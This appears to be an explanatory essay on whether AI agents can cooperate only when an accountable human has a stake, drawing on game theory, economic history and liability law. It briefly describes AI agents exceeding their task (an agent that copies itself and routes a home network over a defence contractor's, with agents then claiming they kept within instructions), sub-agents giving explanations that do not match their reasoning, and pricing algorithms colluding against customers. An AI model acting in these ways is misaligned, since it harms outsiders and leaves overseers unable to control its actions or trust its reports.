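# Does cooperation among AI systems require an accountable human with something at stake?

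## What the necessity claim says

The necessity claim is that AI agents can cooperate only if a human is accountable for what they do and has something to lose. AI agents are programs, most of them now running on large language models, that take a general instruction and carry it out over many steps with little supervision. They compare offers, negotiate, place orders and pay. Cooperation, in the broad sense that game theorists use, means acting so that all parties do better than if each pursued only its own immediate gain. When two agents work for different owners, each side could gain by letting the other down, but both do badly if both do it. People face the same problem, and they overcome it partly because somebody can find out who broke a promise, ask for an explanation and penalize the offender. Many conclude from this that the necessity claim is true.

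### A delivery between strangers

Suppose a furniture maker's agent finds a timber supplier's agent online, and the two agree on a price and a date. The companies have never dealt with each other. If the supplier's agent took the payment and sent nothing, who would lose?

If the supplier's agent cheats by not delivering, the furniture maker loses, but that loss gives the agent no reason to deliver. A loss to the cheating side could. A court might order the supplier to pay damages, if the furniture maker can find out which company the agent was working for. The supplier might lose later orders, if other buyers hear of it. Or the agent might carry on the next morning under a new name, leaving only the furniture maker worse off.

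The furniture maker's agent can cheat too, for example by cancelling the payment once the lorry has left. If each agent must choose whether to cheat before it knows what the other has done, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. It is the standard example of a mixed-motive game, one in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The table gives the buyer's payoff first and the supplier's second, in arbitrary units.

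| | Supplier's agent delivers | Supplier's agent sends nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer's agent pays** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Buyer's agent cancels the payment** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the buyer pays, the supplier gets 5 by sending nothing and 3 by delivering. If the buyer cancels, the supplier gets 1 by sending nothing and 0 by delivering. Cheating (game theorists say "defecting") is better either way, and the buyer's agent can reason the same way, so two agents that care only about their own payoff end with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for language models in games of this kind, uses payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead. The argument still holds, because in a single round between selfish players only the order of the four numbers matters. The outcome isn't much better if only the supplier can cheat. The buyer's agent then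 has to think one step further, but it works out that the supplier will keep the money, so it never places the order.

A penalty of more than 2 for defecting makes cooperating the better choice whatever the other side does, since 5 less the penalty is below 3 and 1 less the penalty is below 0. But this works only if the penalty enters the calculation that selects the move. A fine on the supplier's owner lowers the owner's payoff, and much of the dispute is about whether it also changes what the owner's software does.

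### Accountability and stake

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026), a survey for researchers who build systems of interacting agents, cites a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of accountability. A narrow conception is best for testing the necessity claim, because if "accountable" means little more than "well behaved", as it sometimes does in political talk, the claim is trivially true.

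Bovens gives a suitably narrow definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on the European Union. Accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a superior. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. If we add that the forum must know who the actor is, accountability has three parts: identification, explanation and sanction.

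Bovens could largely take identification for granted because European commissioners have names and offices, which software often lacks. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder who lets an AI agent speed up a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been running partly over a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, the rest report that they kept within their instructions, and nobody claims the agent that approved the routing. Many people could be sued, but it is hard to tell which of them were involved.

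An explanation can be useful even when no punishment follows. Cranefield and Oren describe an imaginary earthquake relief operation in which a supply robot arrives hours late after meeting an obstacle that was not on its map. The human operator questions the robot and learns that it didn't request a new aerial survey because its rules allowed a request only when the map was at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. The operator lowers the minimum age to one hour for all the robots, which should improve the next delivery without punishing anyone.

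Some writers would call that exchange accountability already. Bovens would also want the operator to have some power over the robot, since in his view the possibility of a sanction, even one that nobody ever imposes, separates accountability from volunteering information. He counts even an awkward appearance before television cameras as a sanction. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* adds the condition that those who impose the sanction have a recognised right to do so. A supplier whose customers leave after several bad deliveries has lost money because of its conduct, but nobody has called it to account. Retaliation and lost custom can discipline a party that owes no one an explanation, so cooperation that rests on them does not necessarily rest on accountability.

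A stake, also called skin in the game, is what a party stands to lose if its own decision turns out badly for others. It often comes together with accountability, but either can exist alone. An insurer that covers the timber supplier against claims will lose money if it has misjudged the risk, but nobody will ask it to explain why the timber never left the yard. A public official may have to answer questions in parliament about a failed programme and still keep their salary and post. The necessity claim requires both in the same human, so it would be wrong if an accountable person with little to lose were enough, or if a person with much to lose and no duty to explain were enough.

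The necessity claim may also be wrong that a human must have something at stake. In the timber case, the loss could fall on a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. If the principal is a company, the money ultimately comes from shareholders who may never have heard of the agent, so "a human has a stake" leaves open which human. The loss could also fall on the AI agent itself, if it holds funds or permissions that somebody can take away, or on nobody. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes how this last case might arise. No technical obstacle prevents someone from setting up an AI system that trades shares without human confirmation, using bank accounts it controls. If such a system does harm and has no identifiable owner, it might keep running for a long time. This kind of agent is a useful test of the necessity claim, because any cooperation it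 managed would have to rest on something other than an accountable human.

### Three readings, and what would refute them

The causal reading is a prediction that cooperation among AI agents will not arise, or will not last, unless an accountable human has a stake in their conduct. It draws on how people delegate. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, observe that fiduciary duties (such as a lawyer's legal duty of loyalty to a client) and accountability mechanisms let people trust those who act for them even when they cannot watch closely. One might expect that trust to disappear without those supports. Tewolde and colleagues provide some support for this, since the language models they tested defected throughout in single-round dilemmas with nothing added to encourage cooperation. This is evidence that something was missing, but not that the missing thing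 was a human.

Because the causal claim is universal, one sound counterexample refutes it. To be sound, a counterexample must meet three conditions. Agents must be able to gain by cheating, since agents with identical goals would coordinate anyway. No human can be available to pay the fine if things go wrong. And the cooperation must last for a while, because a single lucky round shows neither that it can last nor that the agents had any reason to cooperate. An experiment can meet these conditions even though researchers built the agents, as long as the researchers lose nothing when one agent cheats another.

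Two kinds of evidence often cited in this debate do not show whether cooperation requires accountability. If agents with accountable owners still cheat each other, accountability is not sufficient, but it could still be necessary. If agents cooperate more when their owners are accountable, accountability helps, but several other things might help too.

A defender of the causal claim would probably do better to restrict it to open markets among strangers. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey chapter for economists, offers some historical support for this restriction: legal identity emerged with the growth of trade and cities, once people no longer dealt only with locals they knew. A counterexample to the restricted claim must involve agents that seldom meet twice, cannot inspect each other's code and can shed a bad record by returning under a new name. Two agents that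 cooperate with each other for a thousand rounds in a laboratory would not refute it. But if the defender narrows "open market" to mean a market without records, deposits or enforceable contracts, the claim that its agents need somebody who can be sued becomes almost trivial.

The constitutive reading is a claim about what counts as cooperation. If two AI agents completed a thousand timber sales and nobody answered for either agent, someone who holds this view could accept that every sale went through and still call it only coordination, because the two systems' outputs merely fit together, like those of traffic lights at neighbouring junctions. On this view, cooperation requires parties who can let each other down and who have to answer for it when they do.

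No experiment can refute the constitutive reading, because both sides agree about what happened. The reading is false on the game theorists' definition of cooperation, since answerability is not part of that definition. Its defender therefore needs a stricter sense of "cooperation" and a reason to prefer it other than saving the claim. Bovens's argument about sanctions is a fair model. He includes them because the definition would otherwise blur a difference that people care about. An opponent could reply with a case that nearly everyone would call cooperation although no one is answerable, or could show that some other feature, such as a shared aim, separates cooperation from coordination.

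The remaining reading might be called the protective reading. Its defenders can accept that AI agents cooperate, and even that "cooperation" is the right word, but they deny that anyone can rely on the cooperation to serve the people it affects unless an accountable human has a stake in it. Those people include the two owners and also outsiders, who do not appear in the payoff table. When two sellers' agents keep prices high together, their cooperation is very successful for the sellers, and each may be getting 3 instead of 1, but their customers pay the higher prices. Hadfield and Koh cite both laboratory and real-world studies in which pricing algorithms learned to collude.

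An arrangement without an accountable human would refute the protective reading if it protected outsiders about as dependably as arrangements with one do. A single good outcome would not be enough, because reliance has to cover a range of circumstances, including those in which cheating outsiders is most rewarding. The comparison has to be with real accountable humans, who do not always protect outsiders either. A sales manager who answers to the board for profits, for example, may welcome the high prices. It therefore matters to whom the human is accountable, which the phrase "an accountable human" does not specify.

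A person can reject the causal claim and still accept the protective one. The colluding sellers are a reason to do so, because the more easily agents cooperate without supervision, the more their customers may want someone to be accountable for it.

### Who leans which way

The proposals closest to the necessity claim call for a known human or company behind every agent. Hadfield (2024), in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*, asks whom a customer would sue if an agent "made off with your deposit", and proposes registering agents, with an identified person or business legally responsible for what each one does. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies whose agents work across organisational boundaries, recommends that a responsible party be identifiable and answerable for each agent. Both proposals concern what ought to be in place.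 They fit the protective reading better than the causal one, and neither depends on the premise that unregistered agents could not cooperate.

Arbel and colleagues also want a human owner whom the law can trace, but they think this is not enough because agents increasingly make decisions that no human reviews. They would also have the law penalize AI agents directly, which they argue could work whether or not the agents are conscious. The two camps overlap, since Hadfield also expects that a world with more agents than people would probably have to make agents themselves liable.

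Game theorists tend to redesign the interaction rather than try to make the parties less selfish. Tewolde and colleagues study four ways of doing so: repeating the game, showing each player the other's past conduct, letting players delegate their move to a third party, and letting them sign contracts for payments that depend on what each does. They prove that under each of these, players who care only about their own payoffs can sustain an outcome that is better for everyone, and the theorem doesn't mention an accountable human. But the players must be able to trust the third party, and the contracts have to pay out, so these mechanisms may still depend on an accountable human among the people who run them.

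## How accountability sustains cooperation among people

Among people who look after their own interests, accountability supports cooperation by making cheating unprofitable. Economists express this as a deterrence condition: a party cooperates when its one-time gain from cheating is no more than the loss it can expect afterwards. If *G* is the gain, *L* the loss and *p* the probability that the loss follows, the condition is

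*G* ≤ *p* × *L*

In the timber sale, *G* is 5 − 3 = 2 when the customer pays. Suppose a court fines cheats 4 but catches only half of them. The expected loss is 0.5 × 4 = 2, which leaves the supplier indifferent between cheating and honesty, so a cautious court would fine a little more. Heavier fines can make up for poor detection only if offenders can pay them. If the court caught one cheat in ten, the fine would have to be 20, and a supplier that owned only 10 could not pay it.

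### Repeated dealings

The loss can also take the form of future orders. Suppose the furniture maker buys timber every month, and the first time the supplier sends nothing, it stops cooperating for good. The supplier puts some weight δ, between 0 and 1, on the next round compared with the present one. The weight is low if the supplier is impatient, or if it thinks the customer may soon close down. A supplier that always delivers gets a total of

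3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

A supplier that cheats now gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which comes to

5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Delivering is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and so

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

A supplier that cares about next month as much as this one will therefore deliver if there is at least an even chance of another order. The sizes of the payoffs matter here, though they didn't in a single round. If the payoff from cheating were 6, the threshold would be 0.6. Cooperation also requires that the dealings have no known end. If both sides know which order is the last, the supplier will cheat on it and the buyer, expecting this, won't pay. With no cooperation on the last order to protect, the same happens on the order before it, and so on back to the first.

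Here the victim, the buyer, both observes the offence and punishes it. Punishing is in the buyer's own interest, since a buyer who expects no timber gets 1 by cancelling the payment and 0 by paying. The supplier has something at stake but isn't accountable to anyone.

In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of the game theory, Wolitzky (2022) points out that the δ required for such cooperation does not depend on the number of players if everyone sees everything, but in a large group nobody sees everything. Suppose a thousand factories share a river, and they can measure only the total pollution, with some error. The group can punish all its members when the total is high, but one factory's discharge hardly changes the total, so this works only if the factories are implausibly patient. Sanctions aimed at individuals require much less patience, but the information available has to grow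 with the group. This is a good theoretical reason to include identification in accountability.

### Enforcement among strangers

A supplier that will never meet the same customer again need not fear that customer's retaliation, so someone else has to punish it for cheating. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community can do this even when its members know only their own experience. In the simplest version, each member cooperates until a partner cheats them, then cheats every later partner. Those partners do the same, and the cheating spreads until it reaches the original offender.

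In this scheme, victims punish others, most of whom are innocent. But a patient trader who has just lost money to a cheat might prefer to keep cooperating, because punishing others speeds the collapse of cooperation. Glenn Ellison, another game theorist, later found ways to soften the punishment so that it is worthwhile for victims to take part.

The scheme has a worse weakness if each member has a small, fixed chance of being someone who always cheats. As Wolitzky explains, cooperation then fails in a large enough population of anonymous traders, however patient the rest are. A member who starts cheating affects everyone else about as little as one more habitual cheat would, and so has little to fear. Recognising one's partners does not help much if any two members seldom meet. Gossip does help, because the amount of information two traders exchange about everyone else grows with the size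 of the community.

Kandori also showed that a community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that changes according to a fixed rule. The result depends on what the label records. Suppose it records only whether a trader has cheated, and traders are meant to punish known cheats by cheating them back, so that punishing a cheat also earns a bad mark. With the timber payoffs, a bad mark must reduce a trader's future earnings by at least 2 to keep the trader honest with an honest partner. But the trader will punish a cheat only if the reduction is no more than 1, because cheating a cheat gains only 1, so no mark can meet both conditions. Wolitzky reports that with payoffs of this shape and records of this kind, universal cheating is the only equilibrium in which every player strictly prefers its own move.

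A community can avoid punishing its own enforcers in two ways. The record can include what the partner did as well, so that later traders can tell a punishment from a fraud. Or traders can punish by refusing to deal, which nobody would want to do to an honest partner. The first remedy suggests that hearing an explanation before imposing a sanction might help for the same reason.

Some evidence from Kenya and Uganda fits this account. Wolitzky describes a study by Edward Miguel and Mary Kay Gugerty of rural western Kenya, where ethnically mixed areas had worse-funded schools and worse-maintained wells. School committees in these areas also put less pressure on parents who were behind with fees. In a laboratory experiment in Kampala, Uganda, people dividing money treated their own ethnic group and others equally well when the recipient could not see who they were, but were considerably more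 generous to their own group when the recipient could. The researchers interpret this to mean that people expected trouble later from those who could find them.

A famous historical example is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants of the eleventh-century Mediterranean whose letters survived in a Cairo synagogue. They sent goods to overseas agents who could easily have embezzled them. The economist Avner Greif argued in articles from 1989 and 1993 that the merchants shared news of dishonest agents by letter, and that all refused to hire an agent who had cheated any one of them. Each merchant had a selfish reason to join the boycott, because an agent whom nobody else would employ had little future income to lose and would have needed higher pay to stay honest.

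The economic historians Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie disputed Greif's reading in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (2012). They found little evidence of collective boycotts in the Maghribi merchants' letters, and a good deal of evidence that the merchants took disputes to court. Greif defended his reading. The logic of the boycott is sound either way, but it is risky to cite the Maghribis as proof that a community prospered on reputation alone.

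### Judges and courts

Letters may be enough to sustain cooperation when merchants all know each other. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) asked in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* how merchants could cooperate in a community too large for that. Their model draws on the Champagne fairs, where merchants from Flanders, France and Italy traded cloth and spices in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. It also draws on the "law merchant", the commercial rules that merchants are said to have developed for themselves.

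No two traders in the model meet twice. A judge keeps a list of unpaid judgments, and before a deal a trader can pay to ask whether the other party is on it. A trader who has asked can bring a complaint if the other party then cheats. The judge investigates and awards damages but has no power to collect them. If the offender refuses to pay, the judgment goes on the list, and from then on nobody will trade honestly with that person.

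Penalties sustain honest trade only if three conditions hold. The penalty must be at least the gain from cheating. The victim's award must cover the cost of complaining, or the victim won't complain. And the penalty must not exceed the value of future trade, or the offender will refuse to pay. One of the numerical examples in Milgrom and colleagues only just meets all three conditions. An honest trade yields each side 1 and cheating yields 7, so the gain from cheating is 6. Asking the judge costs a third of the profit from an honest trade, a complaint costs 3, and half of any payment is lost in the transfer. A penalty that costs the offender 6 cancels the gain and gives the victim 3, just enough to cover the complaint. If each round counts for 0.9 as much as the one before, future trade is worth (1 − 1/3) × 0.9/0.1 = 6, which is just enough to make the offender pay and keep trade honest.

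The judge knows only what victims report, and later trading partners punish offenders. Traders ask about each other because anyone who doesn't ask loses the right to complain and can expect to lose money. They shun offenders because they expect to be cheated by them. Milgrom and colleagues also consider a judge who threatens to damage honest traders' reputations unless they pay bribes. Part of the answer is that the judge has a stake too, because judging is profitable and a judge known for extortion could lose that business.

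The fairs may not have worked like this. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, argue that public authorities enforced the contracts. The counts of Champagne ran four tiers of courts. From the 1170s they also appointed fair-wardens, who by the 1260s could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Town and church courts competed with them for merchants' cases. In 1283–5, after a toll-keeper in Artois imprisoned a merchant from Ypres who was on his way to the fairs, the wardens threatened to exclude every citizen of Artois.

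The counts took this trouble because the fairs made them rich. Around 1275 the taxes on five of the six fairs brought in about 5,800 livres tournois a year. When a French nobleman robbed some moneychangers in 1148, Count Thibault II demanded compensation for them, arguing that such injuries would ruin his fairs.

If Edwards and Ogilvie are right, the Champagne fairs are not an example of trade that flourished without a state. The model still shows that a judge with no power to collect fines can keep traders honest under its assumptions, but not that merchants ever relied on such a judge.

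### Commons and hostages

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that the durable ones had monitors who were either users or answerable to the users. They also had graduated sanctions, which started small and grew with repeated or serious offences. A small first fine may be well below the gain from cheating, but it warns the offender that somebody is watching, and it does not drive out a person who broke a rule by mistake or in a desperate year. The threat of heavier penalties provides the rest of the deterrence.

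Monitoring often took these communities little effort. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule barred villagers from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter, and the official who fined offenders kept half of each fine. Where farmers took turns drawing water from a canal, the next farmer in line had good reason to watch the one before him, because any overrun shortened his own turn.

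The economist Oliver Williamson looked at a different source of loss in *Credible Commitments* (1983). A party can give a hostage, which is something valuable handed over in advance, much as rulers once sent relatives to live at a rival's court. Suppose the furniture maker wants timber cut to a size that nobody else uses. It might pay a deposit, which the supplier keeps if the furniture maker cancels. The supplier notices the cancellation itself and already holds the money, so it doesn't have to find the offender or collect a fine. But the supplier may invent a breach to keep the deposit. Williamson therefore thought that the best hostage is one that matters a great deal to the giver and is worth little to the holder.

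### Punishment that costs the punisher

All these enforcers have something to gain. Bowles and Gintis note in *Social Capital and Community Governance* (2001) that people's willingness to follow their community's norms, and to punish those who don't, seems to conflict with the assumption that people are entirely self-interested. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested this willingness in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002). They put students in groups of four and gave each student 20 units of money. Each unit contributed to a common project paid 0.4 to every member, including the contributor, who therefore lost 0.6 while the group as a whole gained 0.6. If all four contributed everything, each ended with 32 units instead of 20.

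The students played six rounds without punishment and six with it, and never met the same people twice within either set. In the rounds with punishment, they saw what the others had contributed and could then pay 1 unit to take 3 from another member of their group. A selfish student would never pay, because if the offender then contributed more, only strangers would benefit. Yet more than four in five students punished someone at least once. About three quarters of the students contributed 5 units or less in the last round without punishment, while more than three quarters contributed 15 or more in the last round with it.

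Fehr and Gächter attributed the punishment to anger at free riders. Not everyone accepts that such punishment explains cooperation outside the laboratory. Wolitzky notes that Nicolas Baumard and Francesco Guala instead emphasise the threat that people will stop dealing with a cheat, which harms them much less than a fight would.

People sometimes punish those who cooperate. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), by Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter, reports similar experiments with 16 groups of participants around the world. In some places participants punished high contributors as much as low ones, perhaps in revenge for earlier punishment or because they disliked people who made them look bad. Allowing punishment in those places did not increase cooperation, and everyone still bore its cost. Punishing high contributors was more common in countries with a weak rule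 of law and weak norms of civic cooperation.

To allow for this, the deterrence condition has to use how much more likely a party is to suffer the loss if it cheats. Suppose the court that fines half of all cheats 4 also fines a quarter of honest suppliers 4 by mistake. Cheating then raises the expected fine by only 1, from 1 to 2. This is less than the gain of 2, so the supplier cheats. If honest suppliers were more likely to be fined than cheats, the court would encourage fraud. To deter cheating, a sanction has to be much more likely to fall on cheats than on honest parties, so the accuracy of the forum's judgement matters as much as its severity.

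### Taleb's case for shared risk

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader, makes the broadest claim for the importance of having a stake. In *Skin in the Game* (2018), he argues that people who make important decisions must share the risk, and that fairness, commercial efficiency and sound risk management all depend on their doing so.

Part of his case rests on moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the cost. For example, a fund manager might receive 20 per cent of any profit and bear no losses. If a bet offers an equal chance of gaining 100 or losing 200 of the clients' money, the clients can expect to lose 60 on average after the manager's cut, but the manager can expect to gain 10 and so has a reason to take it. If the manager also had to pay 20 per cent of any loss, the same bet would cost the manager 10 on average, which would discourage the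 manager from taking it, as a fine would.

The financial crisis of 2008 is a common illustration. Many American mortgage lenders earned a fee for each loan and then sold the loan, so they had little reason to care whether the borrower could pay. But some of the institutions that failed had kept large risks themselves, and Lehman Brothers collapsed without a rescue. Perhaps the people who made decisions at these banks stood to lose too little personally, or perhaps they did not see the danger, in which case a personal stake would not have deterred them.

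Taleb's other argument covers that case. People who decide badly and bear the losses eventually go bankrupt or lose their position, and others take over. This process doesn't require foresight, but it does require that losses fall on the person who decided, and that there are enough rounds to distinguish bad judgement from bad luck. It removes people who harm themselves, who are not necessarily those who harm others. A supplier that takes payments from strangers and sends nothing will thrive until a court, a boycott or a forfeited deposit makes the fraud expensive. The second argument therefore depends on the same institutions as the first.

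The models support Taleb's claim that a stake is necessary when parties care only about their own payoffs and can gain by cheating. Something has to make these parties lose more by cheating than they gain. The models don't establish his claim for people who also care about others or about keeping their word. Even without punishment, participants in public-goods experiments usually contribute something in the early rounds.

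### Does the loss have to fall on a human?

Economists illustrate these models with merchants, farmers and fund managers, but in the mathematics a player is only a set of payoffs and a rule for choosing moves. The deterrence condition holds if the prospect or experience of a loss changes which move the rule selects, and its derivation doesn't require the player to be human. As Wolitzky mentions, evolutionary biologists study much the same repeated games by working out which fixed strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the other player's last move, spread through a population. A fixed strategy can't fear a loss, but losses still shape the population's behaviour because strategies that do badly become rarer.

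Hadfield and Koh offer the corporation, a more familiar non-human party, as a possible model for AI agents, which might one day hold assets that a court could seize. But the corporation is a weak precedent for accountability without a human who has something at stake, because people still make its decisions and its losses affect their salaries, shares and careers.

The human in these arrangements may still be hard to replace. The models assume that every player has certain traits that people usually have. A merchant has one body and usually one name, cannot easily start again with a clean record, and will need an income next year. Software may have none of these traits, and the 0.5 threshold is meaningless for a decision rule that puts no weight on the next round. Fehr and Gächter's punishers also felt anger, and an enforcer without it would need another reason to punish at a loss to itself.

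The models are evidence against the causal reading of the necessity claim, because they require only that losses affect choices. A program that changes its conduct in response to its own losses can meet this condition even if its owner loses nothing.

A defender of the claim can still point out that enforcement in each case ultimately depended on people who had something to lose. In the law merchant model the judge protects a business, in Champagne the counts protected their revenue, and Ostrom's guards answered to the villagers. This pattern is weak evidence that cooperation requires such people, because only humans could have held those positions at the time.

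## How far a human's stake reaches an AI agent's conduct

A merchant who cheats a customer and then has to pay damages made the decision himself, so the prospect of paying could enter it directly. When an AI agent makes the decision and its principal pays, the payment can influence the agent only through a longer chain:

1. Somebody notices the harm and traces it to the principal.
2. The principal has to pay, and has the money.
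3. The prospect of paying leads the principal to build, instruct or supervise the agent differently.
4. The agent then acts differently.

If one of these steps fails, the principal can have a great deal at stake without that stake changing how the agent behaves. A human stake could still be necessary for cooperation, but the case for the causal reading would be weaker, because a loss that doesn't affect what agents do can't explain why they cooperate.

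### What care is worth to the principal

Suppose the timber supplier lets its agent accept orders without review. Over a year, the agent has a 2% chance of promising wood the yard doesn't have, which would idle a customer's factory at a cost of 100,000. For 1,000, the supplier can test the agent and connect it to the stock records, which reduces the chance to 0.5% and the expected loss from 2,000 to 500. These precautions save 1,500 on average, more than they cost, but the supplier will pay for them only if it receives enough of that saving.

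| Supplier's situation | What care saves the supplier | Does it spend the 1,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Always liable and able to pay in full | 1.5% × 100,000 = 1,500 | Yes |
| Able to pay, but customers trace only 30% of harms | 30% × 1,500 = 450 | No |
| Always liable, but owns only 20,000 | 1.5% × 20,000 = 300 | No |
| Owns 20,000, and customers trace only 30% of harms | 30% × 300 = 90 | No |

The supplier has something at stake in all four cases but takes care in only one. If it can pay in full, care is worthwhile to it only when customers trace at least two thirds of the harms. If customers trace every harm, the supplier must own about 67,000 for care to be worthwhile. If they trace 30%, a court would have to award about 222,000, and the supplier would need to have that much.

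These figures assume strict liability, under which the supplier pays for the harm however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a supplier that took proper care owes nothing, so spending the 1,000 on care removes the whole expected bill of 2,000 instead of three quarters of it. Care is then worthwhile if customers trace half the harms, or if the supplier owns 50,000. The supplier that owns 20,000 would save only 400, so it still does not spend the 1,000. The court must also decide whether the testing was good enough, which is difficult when there is little settled practice to compare it with.

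### Tracing the harm

When each side has one agent, the furniture maker mainly needs to know which company the supplier's agent worked for. Tracing becomes harder when agents pass work to other agents. In Arbel and colleagues' story, for example, a householder's network ended up running over a defence contractor's.

Even the system that delegates the work may not know how it was done. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies to AI systems the economists' account of an employer (the principal) who cannot watch an employee (the agent). In the paper's model, the principal is usually another AI agent, a supervisor that splits up a task, gives the pieces to sub-agents and combines their answers. Each sub-agent works from its own limited text, most of which the supervisor never sees. Nobody can easily read a sub-agent's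 reasons from the numbers inside its model. The sub-agent may reveal its step-by-step reasoning selectively or not at all, and an explanation it produces afterwards need not match how it reached its decision.

Rauba and colleagues focus on the supervisor's control over its sub-agents, but the same gaps would hamper a customer or a court trying to reconstruct events months later. If investigators have an 80% chance of reconstructing each hand-over, independently of the others, they have only about a 33% chance of following a job through five hand-overs, which is close to the 30% at which the supplier stopped taking care.

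Delegating to a machine may also leave more evidence than delegating to a person, as Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) mention in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. A company can log every message its agent sends, which it could hardly do with a sales clerk. But a stranger can use the log only if they can link the agent to the company, and the company has kept the log and hands it over.

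The kind of register Hadfield proposes could supply that link. Hadfield and Koh consider requiring agents to be registered before they can enter contracts, with the registered human or company legally accountable for everything the agent does. People are more willing to sign a contract with someone they can sue. Access to the courts has depended on registration before. In ancient Athens only registered citizens could own land or ask a court to enforce a contract, and modern companies must register with a state to sue and be sued there. The other route Hadfield and Koh consider is to make the agent a legal person with assets of its own.

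In the example, a register that raised tracing from 30% to 70% would be enough to make the solvent supplier take care, most reliably for the agent that signed the contract. If that agent brings in five others, either each of them needs an entry too or the registered owner must be liable for all of them. The second arrangement is simpler for the customer, but it makes the owner liable for software the owner has never heard of. A rule that covers everything the agent does would seem to include its choice of helpers.

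### Deciding whether the principal owes anything

A customer who finds the principal may still lose in court. Hadfield and Koh point out that few legal systems hold people liable for events they could neither foresee nor avoid, and that even strict product liability has exceptions for unforeseeable misuse and outside causes. A supplier might truthfully argue that nobody could have predicted the order its agent accepted.

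Ordinary agency law also limits a principal's liability to acts within the authority it gave or appeared to give the agent. This limit is easy to apply to a sales clerk who sells the company's lorry, but much harder to apply to an AI agent told only to make a million dollars. Hadfield and Koh think developers are working towards this kind of instruction. Almost any profitable act could fall within it, and it isn't clear that users will have reliable ways to narrow it. Hadfield and Koh conclude that AI agents may need new rules of liability and agency, which would change the incentives of the companies that develop them.

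The objection about control is weaker if the purpose of liability is to deter harm. Even if no test could reduce the 2% risk, a supplier that always had to pay for the harm would expect to lose 2,000 a year by running the agent, and would switch it off unless the agent earned more than that. Liability wouldn't improve the agent's conduct, but it would keep some harmful agents out of the market. It may still be unfair to charge people for harm they could not prevent.

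The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved in October 2025, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule is now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. The text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* still allows defendants to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, so a supplier can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what its agent did.

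The bill may change little in practice. In its analysis, *AB 316* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee found no case in which the defence had succeeded and described one attempt, in Canada. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket for his grandmother's funeral and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, acknowledged that it would not make plaintiffs' cases any easier to prove.

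The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes proof easier for the harms it covers. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The manufacturer of a defective product is liable without proof of negligence, and courts can order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, a court can presume either one once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

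But only individuals can claim under the directive, mainly for death, injury and damage to their private property or data. A furniture company whose timber never arrives has lost money on a deal, so it has to rely on contract law. Companies whose agents trade with each other will often be in the same position.

Singapore has concentrated on supervision. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which gives nobody a new right to sue. The framework advises companies to limit what each agent can do, allocate responsibility clearly, and require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also warns that people tend to trust automated systems too much, so approval can become a formality. A company that follows this advice changes its agent's conduct without waiting for a lawsuit, but the companies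 that most need the advice may be the least inclined to follow it.

Whether people penalize a principal outside court depends on whether they blame the principal. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) tested whether people blame a principal less when a machine fails rather than a person. Each of the 149 participants solved logic puzzles, then chose whether a stranger's bonus should depend on their own answers or a delegate's. The delegate was another person for some participants and an algorithm for others, and the algorithm made as many mistakes as the people did. The stranger could then raise or lower the chooser's pay by up to 4 euros.

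People were surprisingly kind about failures. In the groups with an algorithm, strangers gave an average of 8.5 units to choosers whose own answers had failed and 13.0 to choosers whose algorithm had failed. In the groups with human delegates, the averages were 7.3 and 8.3. The difference of 4.5 units in the algorithm groups is barely statistically significant (p = 0.041), and the difference of 1 unit in the other groups isn't significant (p = 0.559). Feier and colleagues don't report a test of whether these two differences differ, so this is weak evidence that machines make better scapegoats than people. Participants didn't seem to expect an advantage either, since 56% delegated when the delegate was an algorithm and 46% when it was a person, a difference that chance could explain.

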